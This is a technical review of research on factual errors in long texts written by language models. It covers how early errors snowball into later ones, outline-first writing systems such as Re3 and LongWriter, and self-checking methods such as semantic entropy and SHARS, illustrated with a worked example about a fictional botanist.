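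These scores mostly measure how closely the wording and variety of a text resemble those of human writing. A model can return to fluent writing after a mistake and still write false sentences that follow from that mistake, so neither study settles whether early factual errors cause later ones.

### False explanations for a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the effect its name. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4:

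- whether a number is prime (it always was);
- whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had);
- whether a series of flights connects two cities (none did).

ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time. The prime number and flight questions take several steps, which a model cannot do while choosing a single token. ChatGPT was right on 40% of all the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime, then claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

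In a new conversation, Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about the false claim in its explanation, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made many errors that they could avoid when they were not justifying an earlier answer. These percentages may be too high, because every claim the models had to check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without checking anything.

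Asking the models to think step by step removed most wrong answers. They made no mistakes on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of prime number questions and 30% of flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims, because an error in the reasoning could affect later steps just as a wrong first word had. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

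This is good evidence that an early error can cause later ones, but the questions were almost ideal for producing the effect. The model had to state its conclusion before working it out, and the rest of the reply only justified that conclusion, whereas few sentences in a biography have to justify the one before.

### Planting errors in tasks that need no stored facts

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors spread when the model has everything it needs. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers could replace the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. They judged only whether the model updated the latest total correctly, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

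The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When the history was correct, three very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at that turn, so length alone hardly affected them. Errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed just as accurate when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer to previous answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that answered directly, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

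Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model continues the pattern in the preceding text, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Nothing in this task requires the model to justify a wrong total. Snowballing may therefore come from imitating unreliable text as well as from keeping a story consistent with a particular false claim. If imitation is the cause, the share of earlier claims that are wrong should affect later errors more than the content of those claims does.

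The DNA task of Amit and colleagues supports the idea of imitation. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer affected the next letter about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Adding errors also lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. But earlier errors explained little of the average decline in accuracy with length, since allowing for them reduced the estimated decline by only about a seventh, from 0.50 to 0.43.

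### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a similar test on factual prose. They asked three models 200 obscure questions and kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one claim on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

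Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact prevented later errors about as well as correcting it, so the result is weaker evidence for snowballing than it looks. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both conditions, 54.6% had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference small enough to be chance. When Sadi and colleagues asked the questions again separately, the models answered only 2 of 111 correctly, so unlike GPT-4 with its false factors, they almost never had a correct answer to return to.

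Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their study design cannot tell apart. Any replacement for the original error may break a chain of claims that supported it, or the model may invent the later claims independently and happen to invent fewer the second time.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the result, because every original answer was chosen for containing a further error. A fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors on average whatever came before it. Having the models write several new continuations after the *original* wrong fact would show how large this effect is. The continuations were also short, with a median of 28 or 29 words, so the test shows little about errors several paragraphs later.

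### Do larger models decline faster?

Chakrabarti argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. The study covers eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. Its results do not support the broad claim, made at the start of the abstract, that larger models are less reliable. The table shows the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of answers to LongFact++, a set of open factual prompts.

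| Model | Start | End | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 72% | 9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 57% | 19 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 49% | 23 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 42% | 20 | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 34% | 15 | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 28% | 17 | 153% |

The end rates here come from multiplying Chakrabarti's starting rates by the relative rises. They are approximate because the starting rates and the relative rises come from different statistical models.

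The largest model has the greatest relative rise in unsupported claims, but it is far more accurate throughout. It makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the two smallest models do at the start. In percentage points, the rise is greatest in the 4-billion-parameter model. Comparing relative rises also tends to make small models appear to decline less, because a rate of 63% cannot rise by more than 59% before it reaches 100%.

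Chakrabarti also fitted the change in the odds of an unsupported claim, a measure without that ceiling. From the start to the end of an answer, the odds rise about 1.5-fold in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.1-fold in the largest, so the faster decline is not just a result of dividing by a small number. The trend is uneven, because the odds rise more in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the 14-billion one.

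On biographies, the relative rise was lower in the larger OLMo model than in the smaller one, but the estimate for the larger model is too uncertain to show a real decline. Size seems to reduce errors more at the start of an answer than at the end. This does not mean that larger models are less reliable overall.

### One unsupported claim after another

Errors could become more frequent towards the end of an answer even if earlier ones did not cause later ones. Chakrabarti therefore compared claims that follow an unsupported claim with claims that follow a supported one. The figures below cover only the four smallest Qwen3 models, and only answers that contained both kinds of claim.

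| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with model size. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the gap stays at 20 or 21 percentage points, so the ratio rises because errors after supported claims become rarer, not because an unsupported claim adds more risk.

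A ratio above one also does not prove that one error causes the next. Suppose that no error affects another, but that 10% of claims are wrong on half the subjects and 50% are wrong on the other half. A wrong claim is then more likely than a correct one to come from a difficult subject, where the next claim is also more likely to be wrong. This difference in difficulty alone produces a ratio of 1.78 across all answers.

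Keeping only answers with both kinds of claim, as Chakrabarti did, lowers the ratio in this example to 1.22, but not to one. Position also raises the ratio. If 10% of claims are wrong in the first half of every answer and 30% in the second half, the ratio is about 1.33 even if errors are independent. Part of the measured ratio may therefore come from difficult subjects and late positions. Comparing claims on the same subject at the same position would give a cleaner estimate.

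The ratios also cast some doubt on Chakrabarti's explanation that a random draw commits the model to a bad token. On 32 prompts, three of the four models had a higher ratio under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, than at a temperature of 1. Errors can therefore cluster in this way without randomness.

### Bias and risk

To explain the clustering, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For every possible next token, the disagreement is

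d = log(model's probability / stronger model's probability).

The average of d, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the *bias*. The variance of d around that average is the *risk*. Together they make up the average squared disagreement:

average of d² = bias² + risk.

Suppose that a model is about to give the date of Ilse Brandvik's field guide, which appeared in 1952, and that each possible continuation is one token.

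| Continuation | Model | Stronger model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1952" | 0.60 | 0.900 | −0.41 |
| "the 1950s" | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.70 |
| "1949" | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.30 |

The bias is 0.96 and the risk is 4.9. Most of the risk comes from "1949", which has a substantial probability under the model but a probability near zero under the stronger model.

Both parts of the squared disagreement, risk and bias², shrank as the Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Bias² shrank faster, so risk's share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

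Chakrabarti also tracked these measures after the first unsupported claim began. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply, then fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took roughly three to five tokens to fall by half. A model's uncertainty can therefore seem low again while it is still continuing from a false claim.

Errors that follow an earlier one could be harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed the first one than for the first one. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Across the four models tested, there were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones, though only about twice as many in Qwen3-8B.

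The weaker signal may partly reflect how Chakrabarti compared the answers. Each sampled answer started again from the original question, so most may not mention a detail that depended on the first mistake in the answer being checked. If none mentions it, they contain no disagreement about it, and semantic entropy is zero. A low score would then reflect the claim's absence from the other answers rather than the model's confidence in it.

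### What the stronger model contributes

Chakrabarti tested the explanation by reducing the risk during writing. The stronger model checked every step. When the weaker model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token, the method adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for a window of two tokens. This reduced the variance of the disagreement between the models, usually by half, and kept the average the same.

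In the six models tested, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%, and for OLMo-3-7B from 60.6% to 39.4%. These are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. Four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because when the adjustment began at the moment of disagreement, every setting that reduced the variance also reduced errors in all six models.

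Keeping the average disagreement constant was meant to stop the stronger model from giving away the answer. In the Brandvik example, halving the variance in this way changes the three probabilities as follows:

| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "1952" | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| "the 1950s" | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| "1949" | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The method makes the correct date less likely, but it nearly halves the chance of the false one, "1949". This works only because the stronger model gives "1949" a very low probability, lower than the weaker model does. The stronger model therefore supplies knowledge of which continuation to avoid.

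In this example, the model also avoids the error by becoming vaguer. Chakrabarti checked that the adjusted answers were equally long and contained about as many claims, within 10%, but "in the 1950s" and "in 1952" each count as one claim. The experiment shows that changing a few tokens can prevent many later errors, but not that the weaker model could have avoided them with its own knowledge.

A further test applied the adjustment only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This test has a selection problem, as did the answers that Sadi and colleagues chose. Every original second claim was unsupported, so rewriting those claims without the adjustment would also have removed some errors. In Qwen3-8B, the adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of the second unsupported claims, but the earlier table shows that half of the claims after an unsupported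 one are supported anyway. Without a comparison group of claims rewritten without the adjustment, this test is weak evidence that risk carries errors from one claim to the next.

### Snowballing against facts exhaustion

Zhao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing the decline within long biographies to facts exhaustion. The two sets of results conflict less when they are expressed in the same measure. For a series of right and wrong claims, the correlation between neighbours is roughly the error rate after a wrong claim minus the error rate after a right one. For Qwen3-8B, that is 0.50 − 0.29, or 0.21. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.1 for GPT-4o, so the two effects differ by only a factor of about two.

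Zhao and colleagues called the effect weak and short-lived, while Chakrabarti treats it as a major cause of error. Chakrabarti's ratios cover only neighbouring claims, so they cannot show that an error affects the rest of a long answer.

The remaining conflict is about causes, and the studies planted very different errors. Zhao and colleagues altered only minor details in a single sentence, which gave the model little to stay consistent with or imitate. Zhang and colleagues studied a wrong answer that the model had to support throughout its reply, and Sinha and colleagues could fill an entire history with errors.

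The two studies also used different models and lengths. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which got more than 90% of its facts right, and requested up to 500 words. Chakrabarti's intervention used smaller models and answers of about 256 tokens, with roughly eight claims each. If a weak model makes several mistakes in its opening sentences, its errors might snowball even if GPT-4o's do not, but no study has compared the two under the same conditions.

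Research agents search for sources and write reports over many steps, so their errors have more chances to spread than those in shorter work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026) looked for errors that support or lead to later ones. In agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of these errors occurred in the first third of the work. But an error has to come before any error it causes, so it will tend to be early anyway. If two errors fall at random points, the earlier one is in the first third 56% of the time. The early concentration alone is little evidence of snowballing. The links between particular errors are more informative, although the method identifies possible dependence and doesn't prove causation.

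On present evidence, facts exhaustion explains the average decline in GPT-4o's biographies better than snowballing does, while snowballing explains errors that follow from a wrong conclusion or premise. The two can also combine, since a model that has run out of reliable facts may make a mistake and then elaborate on it.

### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would control which facts the model can state correctly, the order of those facts in the text, and the errors in the earlier text. Researchers could first ask a model many separate questions about each subject and sort the facts into those it always gets right and those it always gets wrong. They would then have it write a long text that covers both groups in random order, so that difficult facts are no more common near the end than near the start.

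Next, they would stop each text at an early point and have the model continue from one of several versions:

- the original text with a true claim reworded;
- a false claim on which later facts depend, such as a wrong profession;
- a false claim that has no bearing on later facts;
- several such irrelevant false claims.

The reworded version would show how much changes just because the model writes a new continuation. The important measure would be accuracy on facts the model always gets right when asked about them separately. Sadi and colleagues likewise say the direct next step is a test limited to questions the model can answer.

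If errors come only from missing knowledge, the model should get these facts right in every version. If it tries to stay consistent with its mistakes, accuracy should fall mainly after the wrong profession. If it imitates unreliable text, accuracy should also fall after the irrelevant errors, and fall further when there are more of them. If the model gets known facts wrong more often late in the text, even when everything before them is true, neither facts exhaustion nor snowballing can be the whole explanation.

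## Can a model write in steps and catch its own errors?

A model that writes in one pass has no plan to follow and cannot remove a mistake before building on it. Developers can address the first problem by having the model write an outline and then draft one part at a time, and the second by checking each sentence as it appears and discarding the doubtful ones. Neither method needs an outside source. Outlines have made generated texts much longer and, in early systems, more coherent, but there is little evidence that they improve factual accuracy. Checking each sentence removes many unsupported claims, but it takes far more computing and can only catch errors that show up as uncertainty in the model's output.

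### Plan, draft, rewrite, edit

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, built an early outline-first system for stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. They used GPT-3 with an input limit of 1,024 tokens, about a third of a finished story. The system works in four steps:

- **Plan.** The model adds a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline to a short premise.
- **Draft.** It writes four passages for each point. The prompt for each passage contains relevant character details, the outline of earlier parts, a summary of recent events, the current point and the preceding passage word for word.
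- **Rewrite.** The model produces several versions of each passage, and two small classifiers pick the one that best fits the story so far and the outline.
- **Edit.** The system keeps a list of each character's attributes, such as age and occupation, and corrects passages that contradict it.

Readers compared these stories with ones that GPT-3 wrote by simply continuing from its last 768 tokens. They found a coherent plot in 60% of the Re3 stories and 46% of the others, and judged 64% and 44% to be faithful to the premise. Part of the gain in faithfulness may be just because the simpler method cut text from the start of the input, which eventually removed the premise. Current models can fit a whole text of this length in their input.

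Yang and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The share of coherent stories fell from 63% to 47% without the plan, and from 56% to 42% without the rewriting step, which chooses among fresh drafts. Removing the editing step, which repairs a finished draft, made no significant difference.

One reason is that the editing step often missed the contradictions. In a separate test, its detector had an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty text a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The correcting model also sometimes changed things it should have left alone.

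The plan gave some protection against early mistakes. In one story, the system introduced the heroine's future lover as her best friend's partner, but later passages returned to the planned romance. Every prompt restated the plan, so the system had more than the mistaken passage to work from.

### Following a plan too closely

*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) replaced Re3's three-point outline with a detailed three-level one and discarded proposed events that repeated other parts of it. It also added a small model that adjusts the token probabilities during writing to favour text that fits the current outline item. The stories averaged about 3,500 words. Annotators compared passages from 20 stories and judged 68% of DOC's passages coherent, against 45% of Re3's.

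When Yang and colleagues strengthened the control, the text became narrowly focused and repetitive. DOC therefore starts each outline item with the control off and increases it gradually until the passage has covered the item. Even so, annotators found only 59% of the events in the most detailed level of the outline in the text, compared with 38% when the control stayed off.

An outline can limit the damage from a mistake in one passage, but it can also spread its own errors through the whole text. Mistakes in DOC's outlines were rare but particularly damaging, because they led to further mistakes during drafting. If the outline for a biography of Ilse Brandvik wrongly called her a zoologist, that error would be in the prompt for every section.

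### From 2,000 words to 20,000

Later systems used outlines mainly to get longer texts. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words and found that none could write much more than 2,000. They traced the limit to the length of the example answers used in fine-tuning. When they trained one base model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, the longest texts it could write were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

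The AgentWrite pipeline gets around a model's limit on output length without retraining. The model first lists the paragraphs it will write, each with a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes them in order, working each time from the user's request, the plan and everything written so far. This raised GPT-4o's maximum output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000.

Bai and colleagues scored length and quality separately, each out of 100. For a text that is too short, with L words requested and W written, the length score is

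100 × max(0, 1 − (L/W − 1)/2).

A 4,000-word answer to a request for 8,000 words scores 50, and anything below a third of the requested length scores zero. GPT-4o also graded quality and was told to ignore length. The table covers requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words.

| How GPT-4o wrote | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite, parts in order | 86.8 | 87.5 |
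| AgentWrite, parts in parallel | 87.3 | 80.9 |

AgentWrite made the texts much longer, and their overall quality stayed high when the model wrote the parts in order. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, however, the quality score fell from 93.0 in one pass to 90.2 with AgentWrite. Across the whole test, AgentWrite's texts scored about 5% higher for breadth and depth and 2% lower for coherence and clarity. Dividing the work seems worthwhile mainly when the model cannot reach the requested length in one pass.

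The quality scores may be unreliable because GPT-4o was grading its own writing. In a different task, Pham and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether long texts followed particular instructions, and it agreed with the human majority only 39% of the time.

### Repetition between sections

Bai and colleagues noticed that AgentWrite's texts occasionally restated earlier paragraphs and often included summaries, even though the model had all the earlier text in its input.

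Writing the parts in parallel removes that safeguard. Three sections on Ilse Brandvik's childhood, fieldwork and books might each begin by explaining that she was a Norwegian botanist born in 1911. In the AgentWrite tests, parallel writing lowered the coherence score by 6%, which suggests that the parts fitted together less well, but that score doesn't measure repeated content. N-gram counts would also miss most of the repetition if each section worded the fact differently. Splitting every section into atomic facts and counting those that recur would measure repetition more directly.

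When a model writes sections in order, its input keeps growing. Over 20 sections of 500 words, it has to process a total of 95,000 words of its own earlier text. Giving it a summary instead, as Re3 did, keeps the input short. But a summary leaves out details, so the model has no record of whether it has already used them.

*LongEval* (2025) also gives the model the plan and the text so far. For research papers, it adds a step in which the model decides whether a section needs the experimental results before receiving them. Limiting the material for each section could reduce repetition, because the model cannot repeat results it was not given unless they are in the earlier text.

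### What models can do in one pass

A model can write a long text in one pass without it becoming repetitive. The *Suri* models, for example, repeated 5-grams no more often late in their texts than early on. Pham and colleagues had fine-tuned them on books, fan fiction and web pages by human authors, cut to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. When the researchers increased training from one pass through the data to five, the models wrote longer texts with more repeated 5-grams, so the researchers stopped at two passes.

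Texts that rarely repeated phrases could still repeat ideas. Pham and colleagues trained one model on the human texts alone and a second that also learned to tell the right instructions from altered ones. Each model repeated a 10-gram in 3% of its texts. But annotators often complained of repetitive ideas in the first model's writing, and they preferred the second model's texts for coherence 72% of the time.

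Outline-first writing is also used to train models that write in one pass. Bai and colleagues used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long texts and added them to the training data of smaller models, which could then write more than 10,000 words in a single answer. Models trained on repetitive text tend to repeat themselves, and AgentWrite's texts contained some restatement, so this training may increase repetition. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) instead has the model outline, review and refine the work in its reasoning before it writes the final answer.

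By late 2026, open models seldom broke down in texts of a few thousand words. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models prompts asking for at least 2,000 words. They called a text healthy if it did not end in a loop and a judge model gave every sampled stretch at least 6 out of 10 for coherence. At a temperature of 1, 90% to 93% of the texts were healthy, depending on the sampling method.

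The result was much worse when they disabled the end marker and forced ten models to continue stories to 16,000 tokens. Average quality fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to about 2.5 at the end, whichever common cut-off rule they used. The test made models continue after they would have stopped, so it exaggerates the decline users would see. It does suggest that an outline can help with very long texts by giving the model something new to write about.

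### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Some methods have the model check its own claims, because an outline cannot correct an error such as a false date. In chain-of-verification, a method published in 2024, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and revises the draft. In its stricter form, the model answers the questions without the draft in its input, so it cannot copy its earlier mistakes.

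The idea depends on models being better at judging a claim than at producing one. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise most of its own false explanations, but they did not test true claims. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre tested both in *The Future of Facts* (2026). They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. At each stage of training, they asked the models to supply the answer and to judge a correct answer and a wrong one.

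The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could supply them. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they questioned GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On subjects that few texts cover, the models could neither supply nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could supply it too.

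Checking its own claims should therefore help a model most with facts that its training covered moderately well. Checking cannot help much with very obscure facts, because the model doesn't recognise the right answer either. It may also fail on outdated facts. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

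### Semantic entropy on five answers

Instead of asking a model whether a claim is true, a program can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose it asks when Ilse Brandvik published her field guide, and the model replies:

1. "1952"
2. "In 1952."
3. "It came out in 1952."
4. "1949"
5. "In the 1950s."

All five answers are worded differently, so comparing the wording would suggest complete disagreement. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The first three answers therefore form one group. The fifth is on its own, because "1952" implies "the 1950s" but not the reverse.

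In the version that *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses, the probability p of a group is its share of the sampled answers. Here the three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.95.

H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if each had a different meaning. A program can treat a claim as doubtful when H exceeds a chosen threshold.

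The result also depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. A more lenient rule would group "In the 1950s" with the three answers of 1952, since they are compatible. H would then fall to 0.50, and a threshold of 0.7 would lead to accepting the claim instead of rejecting it. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) calls the usual grouping fragile, especially when answers vary in length or have a complex meaning. It also warns that repeated samples from a single prompt can reflect habits of wording, and so proposes rephrasing the question as well.

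Most importantly, semantic entropy measures disagreement, not falsehood. If all five answers were "1949", H would be zero and the claim would pass.

### Rejecting doubtful sentences during writing

Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, use semantic entropy to check a text while the model is writing it. Their method, SHARS, handles one sentence at a time:

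1. The model writes a sentence, and a language model splits it into claims, each paired with the person or thing it describes.
2. The model writes questions about each claim and answers every question several times.
3. If the average semantic entropy for a claim is above a threshold, SHARS treats the claim as a hallucination.
4. SHARS keeps a sentence with no doubtful claims, discards one with only doubtful claims, and has the model rewrite a mixed one from the claims that passed.
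5. The model continues from the text that remains. If it produces a set number of rejected sentences in a row, it stops.

Each question includes an instruction to give all valid answers. Otherwise a question such as "What did Brandvik study?" could produce "mosses" in one sample and "alpine plants" in another, and a true claim would look doubtful.

Papernotes' summary of *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* gives results for Qwen3-32B on biographies from the FActScore test. DoLa is a decoding method that compares predictions from different layers of the network. Self-Endorse checks whether several sampled answers agree with one another. The table includes two settings of SHARS, one aimed at more information and the other at higher precision.

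| Method | Prompts answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| DoLa | 95.6% | 8.2 | 9.3 | 53.1% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, higher precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS more than halved the number of unsupported facts and increased the number of supported ones, so it did not simply shorten the answers. But about a quarter of the facts were still unsupported in the setting that aims for more information.

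Some of SHARS's gain in precision comes from declining to answer some prompts. Even if every fact in greedy decoding's answers to those prompts were unsupported, leaving those prompts out would raise greedy decoding's precision only to 56% on the prompts SHARS answered in its first setting, and to 63% on those it answered in its second. Declining can therefore explain at most about 4 of the 21 points gained in the first setting and 11 of the 26 in the second, and the rest must come from better answers.

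### What rewriting and checking cost

In a separate comparison that Papernotes reports, rewriting mixed sentences raised the share of prompts SHARS answered from 54.4% to 91.8%. Precision was higher without rewriting, at 73.5% against 69.4%, but that could be entirely because SHARS answered fewer and perhaps easier prompts.

Rewriting can also let errors through. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ways of repairing answers based on supplied documents. By the ratings of all three judge models, answers contained more hallucination after rewriting than after simple deletion. The ratings differed widely on how much rewriting helped, with the share of hallucinatory answers falling by 28 percentage points under one judge and only 1.5 under another. Replacing a claim with text from the source could also go wrong, as when a sentence about a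 restaurant's menu replaced an unsupported claim about its ambiance.

SHARS needs a lot of computing because it asks repeated questions. For a biography with 16 facts, asking three questions about each fact and sampling five answers to each question requires 240 short answers, before counting any rejected sentences. Papernotes puts the total at roughly 10 to 50 times the computing of greedy decoding, though SHARS reached the same precision as Self-Endorse with a third to a half of the computing.

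A measure of uncertainty that takes less compute might be enough. When Li and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with a simple measure based on token probabilities, precision was still 70.1%, compared with 63.2% for Self-Endorse. This suggests that checking each sentence matters more than the choice of detector, at least on this test.

### Does the model's doubt reveal its errors?

The detector in SHARS is far from reliable by itself. Papernotes reports an AUROC of 72.9% for it on a set of biographies by Qwen3-32B, compared with 66.2% for ordinary semantic entropy. At 72.9%, the detector would rate a randomly chosen true claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen false one about 27% of the time.

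Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that output probability and entropy did not reliably beat random guessing at separating correct claims from incorrect ones in long answers (*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*). A token can have a low probability simply because the sentence could have been worded in many ways.

Comparing several whole answers works better, but it fails when they share the same false premise. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented a biography to match. Its other sampled biographies were much the same, so comparing them revealed little uncertainty. When asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers.

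Fan and colleagues turn each claim into up to three short questions, have the model answer them separately from the biography, and measure how often the answers contradict that claim or an earlier one. On FActScore biographies, the contradiction rate was 32% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT-4o. On LongFact, which covers better-known subjects, the rates were 9% and 3%.

GPT-4o's consistency may make its errors harder to detect through self-checking. Fan and colleagues also tested how well agreement between samples identified false claims in biographies. The detection score was 0.73 for GPT-4o and between 0.82 and 0.90 for the five open models. If stronger models repeat their remaining errors more consistently across samples, comparing samples will be less useful for finding those errors. One model is too few to establish this pattern, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable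 than GPT-4o.

A model's internal activity may still contain signs of an error that do not show in its output. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on this activity. Using a single answer, the classifiers detected hallucinations about as well as methods that need many samples. This is compatible with the findings of Qin and colleagues, who looked at output probabilities. Such classifiers could make checking during writing take much less computation, but they need labelled examples and might instead learn features of the subject or style that tend to accompany errors.

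### When answer length works as well as a detector

A detector can also score well by picking up the length of answers rather than the model's doubt. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on three sets of short questions, using answers from two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Simple measures, such as the average length of the sampled answers or how much their length varied, often matched or beat semantic entropy and more elaborate methods.

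Many earlier evaluations overstated how well detectors worked because they marked answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even when they are correct. When a language model judged correctness instead, the AUROC of one perplexity-based detector fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one set of questions. Semantic entropy held up better than most, averaging 0.76 and 0.71 for the two models.

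The study's way of counting errors may also make length look like a better predictor of hallucination than it is. It counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than a correct one-word answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that long answers are usually false.

The length of an answer cannot replace a method like SHARS, because it does not identify which sentence in a biography is wrong. The equivalent shortcut in a long text would be a claim's position, because later claims are more often unsupported. A detector that flagged the second half of every answer would probably beat random guessing, so evaluations of sentence-level detectors should report how much better the detectors are than position alone.

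### Whether rejecting the first error prevents the rest

Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy is a weaker signal of errors just after a first error, so checking a finished text may miss many of the later ones. The argument for SHARS is that rejecting the first error as the model writes prevents the later ones.

Checking for errors during writing could leave far fewer false claims than checking the finished text. Suppose a wrong profession would lead to three more false claims, and a detector catches 70% of first errors but only 40% of those that follow. Checking the finished text would leave an average of 0.3 + 3 × 0.6, or 2.1, of the four false claims. Checking during writing would prevent all four 70% of the time, provided the replacement sentence was correct. The other 30% of the time, the first error would stay and the detector would miss 60% of the next three, leaving an overall average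 of 0.3 × (1 + 3 × 0.6), or 0.84 false claims.

SHARS's overall results fit this argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the method just removes doubtful claims wherever they occur. One comparison in Papernotes favours the second explanation. After rejecting a sentence, SHARS temporarily leaves it in the model's input while the model writes the next sentence, so that the model moves on to new material. If false sentences in the input were a major cause of new errors, this should lower precision. But precision was 69.4%, compared with 64.8% for an alternative that relied on temperature to produce a different sentence.

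Differences in the share of prompts answered could explain at most 2.7 of those 4.6 points. The comparison is not decisive, because SHARS also checks the next sentence and may catch any error that a rejected sentence causes there. A fairer test would be to apply the same detector and rewriting to finished one-pass answers and check whether SHARS still does better.

Early rejection also depends on the model being uncertain about its first error. If the model gives the same wrong profession every time, SHARS will accept it and build the rest of the biography on it. Sampling more answers will not help, because only evidence from outside the model can contradict the error.

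## Retrieving sources while the answer is being written

Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents and gives them to the model as material for its answer. The simplest systems search once, using the user's question as the query, before the model writes its answer. Others keep searching as the model writes, either at fixed points or when a sentence looks doubtful. In tests on long answers, the first search brought most of the improvement. Later searches helped most when one fact was needed to search for the next.

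### What the opening question leaves out

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* that a long answer needs information that the user's question does not mention. If a user asks for a summary about Joe Biden, a search for his name may find a general article but miss the details the model needs when it writes about his education or the date of a campaign announcement.

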